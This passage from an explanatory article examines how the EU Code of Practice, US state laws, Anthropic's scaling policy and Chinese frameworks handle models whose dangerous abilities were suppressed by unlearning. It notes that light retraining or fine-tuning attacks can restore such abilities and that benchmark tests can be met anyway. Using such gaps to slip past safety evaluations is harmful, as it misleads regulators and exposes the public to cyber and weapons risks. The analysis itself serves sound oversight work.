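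It is harder to judge whether the six weeks achieved anything. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. A delay would be much easier to evaluate if it ended with a published test, such as whether a classifier withstands a stated amount of outside attack.

### What the rules ask

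The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to rules for adjusted models. It is voluntary, but developers of models that could pose "systemic risk" can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, the systemic risks it covers include cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives examples of suitable mitigations, including filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, for instance by limiting it to approved users or not publishing the weights at first. The chapter says mitigations should be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks for the way the developer plans to release the model.

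Developers also must define "trigger points" for further, lighter evaluations during a model's life. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues list training compute, stages of development and user access as possible triggers. Under the chapter, a developer must update its report on a model if further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. A developer that fine-tuned a dangerous ability out of a model already in use would therefore normally have to reassess the model before relying on the change.

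The Code has fewer requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. For example, the developer doesn't need an independent outside evaluation. The developer must show that the model's scores on simple benchmarks are no higher than the assessed model's, and that no other known difference is likely to increase the risk. An unlearned model could easily meet the first condition, because unlearning lowers benchmark scores whether or not it removes the ability. The second condition should exclude a model that can easily relearn the ability, but only if the developer counts easy relearning as a known difference. The Code treats fine-tuning attacks as a threat, but lets the developer decide how much retraining its model should withstand.

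American state laws are less specific. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take when a model crosses a threshold. New York's law is similar. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe both as centred on transparency. A developer could name unlearning as its precaution and follow its framework exactly, even if training the model on ten examples restored the dangerous capability.

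Anthropic's scaling policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the policy has no step at which a failed test blocks a release. If he is right, it also wouldn't stop Anthropic from returning an adjusted model to use before re-testing it. Anthropic has been stricter in practice. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards for Fable 5, and Anthropic has promised to share, for independent testing, the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks. This promise covers safeguards in general and sets no standard for showing that a capability is gone.

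In China, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to keep testing their models throughout their life. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI goes further and sets "red lines" that can trigger limits on a model's development or release. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report that its recommended tests for biological risk include WMDP's biology questions. A little retraining can undo unlearning on those questions, so a developer could use unlearning to bring an open-weight model back below a red line in tests, but anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it past that line again. Testing models again after retraining them would fix much of this.

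China's government has proposed a firmer rule. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. The ban was still a proposal when Ding and Anderson reported on it in mid-November.

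Much would depend on how officials decide what a tool is "capable of". If they test only the model as its developer released it, a company could suppress the ability, publish the weights and still comply. If they also count abilities that a foreign buyer could restore by retraining, many strong programming models might fail, and companies would have more reason to withhold their weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship.
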